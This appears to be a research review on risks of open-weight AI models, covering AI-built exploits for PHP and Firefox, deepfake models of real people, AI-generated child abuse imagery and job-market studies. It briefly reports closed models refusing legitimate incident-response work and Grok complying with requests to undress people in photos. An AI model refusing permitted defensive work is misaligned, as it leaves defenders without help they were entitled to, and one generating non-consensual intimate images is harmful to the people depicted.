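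Amazon recorded an attempted PHP attack on 17 October, four days before the flaw became public, and could not explain how the attacker had obtained the details. The 24 firewalls were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The security firm Dream Research found signs that the attackers used AI tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

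Other attackers were less successful. When the threat-intelligence firm ELLIO replayed a Brotli attack in its laboratory, the last stage failed in all 50 attempts. The Plex attackers had an easier task because a researcher had published a description of the flaws about a day before they started, and they broke into machines whose owners had not installed a fix that had been available for more than two months.

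Closed models found at least some of these flaws. Ryan Austin, a security researcher, discovered the PHP flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he could use through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. He worked with PHP's maintainers to fix the flaw. Hacktron's *php2shell* credits researchers using closed models with almost every recent high-profile exploit, including those for GitLab, and says nothing comparable had come from open models.

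That list includes only publicly announced discoveries. A vetted researcher gains a reputation by publishing a flaw, while a criminal who found one with a downloaded model would keep it secret. Still, October's disclosures are poor evidence that open models had set off a wave of attacks. They are better evidence that closed models had helped uncover a great many flaws at once, and that attackers then rushed to exploit them before everybody had updated.

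### A test with the PHP exploit

The mass break-ins that many people expected did not happen, even though PHP runs about 69 per cent of the websites whose programming language outsiders can identify. One reason is that an exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on another, because the details depend on how each server is set up. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to every new kind of target without being able to look inside it.

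Hacktron suspected that attackers' models were not good enough for this work. It gave five models the same working exploit and asked each to adapt it to a private copy of MediaWiki (the software behind Wikipedia) configured like a real website.

| Model | Type | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
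| GLM-5.3 | Open | Failed | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed | Over 18 h | $120 |

GLM-5.3 came closest. It built an exploit that worked on a local copy but not against the remote target. The other two never completed the first stage. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about as much as the closed models, so spending does not explain the difference.

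This was one task, and Hacktron reports one result per model. An experienced hacker might have helped GLM-5.3 past the last obstacle, so the test is better evidence of what a model can do for a novice than for an expert. Hacktron also has a partnership with OpenAI, whose model was one of the two that succeeded. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's. ExploitBench gives the model its own copy of the vulnerable program to experiment on, and GLM-5.3 did well under similar conditions in Hacktron's test but failed when it had to attack a machine it could not inspect.

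Hacktron's researchers were more impressed with open models when the task was only to find flaws. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini had several models search the code of a small web application for 15 flaws that its maintainers had recently fixed. The open models did only slightly worse than the best closed ones. All the fixes were more recent than the models' training data, so the models could not have remembered them.

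Hacktron also tried Mythos on a public challenge in which anyone who broke into a PHP server could take the Bitcoin stored there. The model got an exploit working on a nearly identical private server in under two hours. Its attempts on the real server kept failing because so many other people were attacking the server that it crashed every minute or so.

The company offered two explanations for the shortage of successful PHP attacks. One was that stolen data is hard to turn into money and criminals risk prison. The other was that most attackers have only open models to work with, because the providers of closed models vet and monitor their users. This second explanation is only partly right. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026), so many attackers had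 been using a closed model until Anthropic stopped them. The explanation is more plausible for the most capable closed models, which companies offer only to approved users.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, several people warned about what would happen if such a model escaped control. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe once such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers could choose from unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Some people thought this had already happened with GLM-5.2 in June. Saxe wrote in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers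 could now run a capable hacking agent on eight data-centre processors in a warehouse, and that nobody could stop them.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, disagreed. In early autumn, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was by then as dangerous as Mythos had been, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to increase the number of security incidents, but thought it would speed up existing trends rather than suddenly increase the danger. He also pointed out that the people giving warnings had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

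On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what he now called a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, and considered Mowshowitz's warning one of the more reasonable ones. He still thought that Wiblin and Anthropic had exaggerated. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just suspended withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, but Lambert did not think this proved much, since thieves have been robbing such exchanges for years.

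The quiet September and the busy October do not settle the argument. By the time GLM-5.3 became public, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software for several months. An attacker with the same abilities in April would have had far more flaws to exploit, so the lack of a disaster in September is weak evidence about Lambert's hypothetical release. October does not refute him either, because the flaws traced to an AI model so far came from closed models.

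Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested the danger more directly. It told GLM-5.3 which version of a browser to attack and showed it the changes made since then to the browser's public code. Some of those changes were security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model had to identify those fixes and then build an attack on the version people were still using.

GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and cost about $1,000. An attacker could copy files from a Firefox user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed.

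The six successes were not fully independent, because each time the model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's last layer of protection. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version. Lambert added that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the malicious page, which is possible but adds another step that can fail.

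Even so, Epoch AI's result is the best evidence that the assumptions of February 2024 need revising. A person with $1,000 and a downloaded model could have attacked an up-to-date copy of a major browser, and no company could have noticed the misuse or closed an account. Epoch AI advised software makers to deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

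### Open models in defence

Lambert said his view is closer to the idea that open models provide a balance between attackers and defenders. The clearest example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach involving OpenAI after closed models refused to help.

Such refusals are hard to avoid because a request to analyse an attack can look like a request to carry one out. Pedhapati and colleagues complain that some closed models block security work, and that others do it badly with no notice that a safeguard has intervened. A defender who runs an open model avoids both problems and keeps its confidential records private. The model does not need to be the best available. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating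 incidents and finding flaws, even though it was far behind them at building exploits.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, called this overstated. Delangue is right that defenders can share a fix or a detection rule with everyone, but each protects only those who install it, and an attacker needs to find just one organisation that hasn't.

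Closed models still give defenders better tools than any criminal can download, as Kapoor and colleagues assumed they would, but the lead is now a matter of months. How much it helps depends on how quickly defenders use it. In the first week after the PHP flaw became public, the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67 per cent, according to the security company Wiz, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Some had tried to update and failed. In October, the volunteers who run Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system, mistakenly installed a version of GitLab without the fix for the earlier flaw. After attackers targeted them, they installed a newer version, but then learned that GitLab included the fix in its official packages and that they had built theirs another way.

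## How were open image models used to abuse real people?

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models added considerably to this kind of abuse and that it would be hard to defend against. In the same analysis, they rated the added risk from automated tools for finding software flaws as low.

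People used Photoshop to make abusive images of real people long before open image models existed, and simple face-swapping programs became popular in the 2010s. By 2020, two years before Stable Diffusion came out, a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Because this risk already existed, Kapoor and colleagues had to show what open models made worse.

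Open models mainly reduced the skill needed to make fake pictures of real people. A convincing Photoshop fake takes a competent person some time, and the next one takes just as long. With an open model, one person can fine-tune a copy to depict a particular woman and share it, and anyone who downloads that copy can make pictures of her by typing descriptions. Many image models are small enough to run on a MacBook or an iPhone, where no company can refuse the request.

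A sexual image can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, whereas a phishing email has to deceive someone to do harm. Social media companies can take down known images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates takedown requests across platforms. Takedowns help much less when people share the images in anonymous or encrypted groups.

### Models made to depict one person

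Most people who adapt an image model to a new subject use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a website for sharing image models, for models of real people. They found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity", four-fifths of them made with LoRA. Users had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

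Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the models, so each account's models were downloaded about 5,300 times on average. One account had uploaded 975 models. One person can make many downloads, but the figures fit the argument that a few people with some skill can supply many people who have none. Some uploaders said they had used only about 20 photographs, and a good home computer could do the training.

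Some of the people depicted were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models carried a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models of people they named, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one such request for a private person with no significant public presence online.

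Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified 2,083 that depicted a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. They found no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

The study counted models and downloads, not abusive images. For ethical reasons the researchers did not generate any pictures, and they could not see what users had made at home. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and well under 1 per cent had the tag "nude". But Civitai already banned suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise what a model was for. The share of downloads that led to sexual images is therefore unknown. The figures also leave out models that people shared privately.

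Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month the company Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44 per cent of the new LoRA versions of Flux on Civitai depicted real people. Civitai may have been growing anyway, but the timing suggests that a better open model led directly to more models of real people. Nobody has comparable evidence that better open models led to more phishing.

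### Images of child sexual abuse

In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation, published *Generative ML and CSAM*, which Kapoor and colleagues later rated as complete on all six steps. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) reported that hobbyists' improvements to open image models had made computer-generated adult pornography much more realistic, and that offenders were using the same models and techniques to produce images of child sexual abuse. They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common very soon.

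The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery and has it removed, saw its first AI-generated examples in the spring of 2023. Those had obvious mistakes, but by October its analysts had trouble telling the most convincing ones from photographs. IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) describes a study of one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Twelve analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal. They judged 2,562 to be criminal under the British law on realistic images and another 416 under a separate law covering drawings and cartoons.

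According to the IWF, offenders could legally download everything they needed and then generate images offline "with no opportunity for detection". Critics of open models had warned about this loss of monitoring.

The later figures come from the IWF's work across the internet, so they are not directly comparable with the forum study.

| Period | Realistic AI-generated images | Realistic AI-generated videos |
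|---|---|---|
| September 2023, one forum | 2,562 | Not given |
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not given |

The video counts are from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), and the 2026 figure is from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 2024 figure is an estimate based on IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which reports 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. That implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images.

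Still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. A single year's counts can mislead because they depend on where analysts look, and because one offender can produce a large set in an afternoon. The number of separate reports containing realistic AI material rose more steadily, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

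AI-generated pictures made up only about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But they can harm real children. Offenders have fine-tuned models on photographs of known victims to produce new images of them, and altered ordinary pictures of children they know.

Some of those children seek help from Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline that lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026)). These numbers include images edited without AI.

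None of the counts separates open models from closed ones. The 2023 reports suggest that offenders mainly used open models at first, because they wanted to work offline and to fine-tune. By 2025 the IWF was also finding the material on chatbot websites and describing single applications that need no technical skill. These applications may run on open or closed models, and an analyst usually cannot tell which from the picture alone.

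### The illegal images in LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images with text descriptions. The non-profit LAION had collected the links automatically from the web. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that some of them led to images of child sexual abuse.

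Thiel was able to establish this without looking at the images. A program called PhotoDNA computes a fingerprint of a picture, which stays much the same if the picture is resized, and compares it with those of known abuse images. Thiel also used software to search for pictures similar to the matches, and passed the results to child-protection organisations. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The study covered more than 32 million entries, and the researchers thought the confirmed number was probably "a significant undercount" (The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023)).

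Thiel wrote that the few thousand illegal images, among billions, did not necessarily add much to what the models could produce, because a model can already combine things it has learned separately. He thought they probably still had some influence, particularly where the list contained the same picture of a victim many times.

Thiel could do this research because LAION had published its list. Outsiders cannot check a closed developer's training data in the same way, so they could not verify OpenAI's statement to Fortune (2023) that it did not use LAION's data. But a closed developer could withhold a model trained on bad data. Google used a LAION dataset for its image model Imagen, but decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit found pornography and racist slurs.

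LAION withdrew the list at once. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version that left out 2,236 links child-protection groups had helped it identify. People who had downloaded the original still had it, and the change did not affect models already trained on it.

Stability AI had tried a broader filter before Thiel's study, removing most sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the result and stayed with version 1.5. Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted its official copy from Hugging Face in August 2024. Other copies remained, and some months later Hawkins and colleagues found that people were downloading version 1.5 from the site more than three million times a month.

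### Civitai and the payment companies

Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping the spread of general image models was no longer feasible, but that cracking down on versions tailored for abuse was feasible and warranted. Most of the tailored versions were on Civitai. Its rules in 2024 prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. A model could stay on the site as long as the sample pictures on its page were innocent.

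Civitai enforced some of its other rules well. It banned photorealistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery. It could presumably have removed the models of adults as well.

Civitai acted against content depicting real people in May 2025, when it risked losing its means of taking payments. It first stopped paying creators for this content and made it harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. On 22 May, it announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, including harmless ones. Civitai's notice, *Policy Update* (2025), called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The company also cited new laws in the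 United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A similar site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted sexual content and models of celebrities under the same pressure (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies, and 404 Media later found about 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, roughly one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted, but the company seemed to act mainly when somebody complained.

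The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but nobody has measured whether people made fewer abusive images as a result. The site banned the models only when its income was threatened, despite earlier complaints from women and two years of press coverage.

### Laws in the United States and Britain

When Hawkins and colleagues wrote their paper, the United States had various state laws on AI-generated intimate images but no federal ban. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, three days before Civitai's announcement. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Act does not prohibit making an image and keeping it private, or publishing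 a model that can make one.

Britain has gone further. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to share fake intimate images of an adult without consent, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create them or ask someone else to. Realistic computer-made images of child abuse were already illegal under older laws, but in 2023 the IWF called the legal status of the models themselves complicated. Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that the government had since made it illegal to adapt an AI model to produce such images or to distribute such a model, with a prison sentence of up to five years for developing one.

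This last law comes closest to addressing the particular problem of open models, because it applies to the person who prepares the tool, even if the police never find the pictures that others make with it. It doesn't cover a general-purpose model that somebody could adapt, and the IWF still complains that British law does not require companies to test their models before release.

Police can rarely see what someone does on a home computer, so laws against creating abusive images are hard to enforce until the images circulate. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, therefore concentrates on the platforms. In September 2026 it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

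### The Grok scandal

Around New Year 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that they could get its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok's image generator was a closed model, so its operator could have refused these requests, but it often did not.

Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics examined images from a sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these, 81 per cent showed people who appeared to be women and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to classify the images, so the ages are the model's estimates. "Minimal attire" also includes legal images, and the sample does not show how many of the subjects were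 real people who had not consented.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service and whether it took illegal images down quickly. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to have the site blocked (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*). Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

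X said it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but journalists who tested it afterwards could still get some images of this kind. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October.

The scandal shows that keeping the weights private is not enough to prevent this abuse. A closed model with weak safeguards that is built into a social network may even be worse for the victims than a downloaded one, because the person making the image doesn't have to install any software and can publish it to a large audience in the same step.

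The Grok case does not show that open and closed models are equally dangerous. People made the Grok images in public, where a researcher could collect 50,000 posts, but nobody can count what users of Civitai's models have produced at home. Grok was also one service with unusually loose rules, so its failure is weak evidence about closed services that refuse these requests. And once the abuse became known, regulators could investigate the company behind Grok, and the company could change the model for every user at once, which no one can do for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

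Grok makes marginal risk harder to measure. Measured against a closed service that undresses people on request, an open model seems to add less harm than it did in February 2024, although it is no safer. But Kapoor and colleagues' original conclusion still seems right for models fine-tuned to depict one person, because a closed service can refuse to make or host such a model, while people who have the weights can make one without asking permission.

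## Did the models disrupt knowledge work?

When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, hardly any employer had used a language model long enough for economists to measure the effect on jobs, so they could only estimate which jobs the technology might change. The best-known estimate came from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by three researchers at OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania. It reported that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent.

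### What "exposure" measured

The researchers worked from O*NET, a US database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without making the result worse. Some tasks met this test with ChatGPT alone. Others would meet it only if somebody built suitable software around the model, such as a legal research tool, and the researchers gave these half weight:

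exposure of a job = share of tasks exposed directly + ½ × share exposed only with extra software

A job with 20 equally important tasks would have an exposure of 35 per cent (3/20 + ½ × 8/20) if ChatGPT could halve the time for three of them and extra software could do the same for eight more.

The estimate depends heavily on the half weight given to software-dependent tasks. About 3 per cent of workers were in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed, according to the human raters' scores, when only direct exposure was counted. The share rose to as much as 49 per cent when software-dependent tasks were counted in full. Much of the predicted effect therefore depended on products that companies had yet to build.

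The raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but not most of the jobs, and some of their scores look odd, such as rating barbers as fairly exposed. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the tasks, and its ratings broadly agreed with the human ones at the occupation level. Well-paid jobs tended to score higher than badly paid ones, whereas earlier automation had mostly affected routine work such as bookkeeping and assembly.

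The study counted a task as exposed whether the model would help the worker or replace them, and it gave no timetable. Its figure of 19 per cent of workers was therefore not a forecast of job losses.

### The first experiments

Two MIT economists, Noy and Zhang, measured time savings in an experiment while Eloundou and colleagues were estimating them. In January and February 2023 they gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that this group took 40 per cent less time than the others, who averaged 27 minutes, and produced work of 18 per cent higher quality. People from the same occupations graded the texts without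 knowing who had used ChatGPT.

Participants who had done badly on the first task improved most, largely because ChatGPT did the writing. A third of the group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who edited usually spent only a few minutes doing so, and longer editing did not bring better marks. The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, fairly generic prose and did not require precise facts or inside knowledge of a company. Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in ordinary work.

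*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as they did their jobs for a large American software company. The company gave the agents an assistant that suggested replies and links to technical documents. The assistant's developer had fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT on past conversations, labelling those from the company's best agents. The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, two years before ChatGPT. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet.

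Their data covered 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The most likely explanation is that the assistant passed the best agents' habits on to beginners.

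A later experiment in Alibaba's customer service suggests that faster work is not always more successful. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI suggestions shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce how often customers came back within three days. The suggestions also disrupted the work of the top agents.

### The consultants whom GPT-4 misled

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

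About half of the consultants were given 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, including proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and received marks for quality about a third higher than those without it. The gain in quality may depend partly on who does the marking. When design students with experience of footwear judged the creativity of the ideas from the first task, the improvement was only 12 to 14 per cent.

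The other consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the notes changed the answer.

| Group | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and the introduction | 60% |

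Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 clearer and more persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a client would have had more trouble spotting the mistake. The introduction to GPT-4 that one group received seems to have made its results worse, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the task so that GPT-4 would fail at it without careful guidance. The result shows that experienced people working in their own field can fail to notice when a task is beyond a model's abilities, but it doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. Newer models may well solve the problem.

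### Programmers who thought they were faster

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's Codex model. Researchers asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with Copilot finished about twice as fast as those without it. The result suggested that programmers would benefit greatly, but the task was small and self-contained, and much professional programming consists of changing large programs that already exist.

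METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested that kind of work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers to carry out 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

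METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both estimates were so uncertain that AI may have had no effect or slowed the programmers slightly.

By then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part in the study, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI helps most on such tasks, so the study probably underestimated the gain. METR called its data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, but thought AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

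| Experiment | Participants | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | GPT-3.5 | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | A fine-tuned GPT model | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | Better and faster on 18 tasks, less accurate on one |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced programmers | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time |

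All the models in the table were closed, as was Codex. These experiments therefore test generative AI and provide no evidence about publishing weights.

### Why faster tasks need not mean fewer jobs

An experiment measures the time a person saves on one task, and most jobs consist of many tasks. The saving across the whole job is:

time saved at work = share of time spent on the task × time saved on the task

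If a marketing manager spends a quarter of the week writing, and a chatbot cuts that time by 40 per cent, the manager saves 10 per cent of the week. The employer could then do the same work with 10 per cent fewer hours. But cheaper work may also bring in more orders, so the number of hours the employer needs is:

new hours ÷ old hours = (1 + growth in work) × (1 − time saved)

The employer still needs 5.5 per cent fewer hours if the amount of work grows by 5 per cent, but 8 per cent more if it grows by 20 per cent. Noy and Zhang thought that demand for software might expand massively if software became cheaper, but were less sure that companies would want much more advertising.

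Workers may also fill the saved time with other duties, some of which the technology itself creates. These changes would not show up in statistics on pay and hours, and two economists found no visible effect on either in Denmark.

### What the payroll records show

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 from 11 occupations that seemed likely to be affected first, including journalists, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

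By December 2024 they found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day and reported large benefits. Eighty-five per cent of chatbot users said they had put the time they saved into other tasks. Between 8 and 18 per cent, depending on what their employer did to promote AI, had taken on new tasks, such as checking the model's output or writing rules for its use. The main visible change was that users were somewhat more likely to have moved to a different occupation, often a better-paid one.

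*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and also found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations on Eloundou and colleagues' measure.

The exception was workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

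AI may be part of the cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology companies. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use it more for assistance, employment has been steady or rising. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. In their summary of the findings, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists call these patterns descriptive and decline to say how much of the gap AI caused.

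The Danish study makes it harder to blame AI for the whole gap. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career jobs in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect a steeper decline where they were encouraged. AI could still be contributing if some firms hire fewer beginners because they expect it to do the work soon, whether or not they have adopted it. The Danish records may also miss later effects, because they end in 2024, before programming agents became common, whereas ADP's run to the middle of 2026.

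Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI was still a minor part of many jobs. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter, 53 per cent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's survey, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. Employees and managers can misjudge AI's effects, as the programmers in METR's study did, but they would probably notice a large effect on profits.

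### Freelance writers and illustrators

Demand for freelancers can fall much faster than employment, because a client who no longer needs an illustrator doesn't have to dismiss anyone. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Demirci and colleagues found that online job postings for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual work after generative AI arrived. Postings for image creation fell by 17 per cent. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) mentions double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling after the image models Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 were released.

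Not every study found this. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) examined image-related work on an online job market after the first public text-to-image model appeared. It concluded that such models might not yet be powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of jobs. Image models have improved a great deal since that early result.

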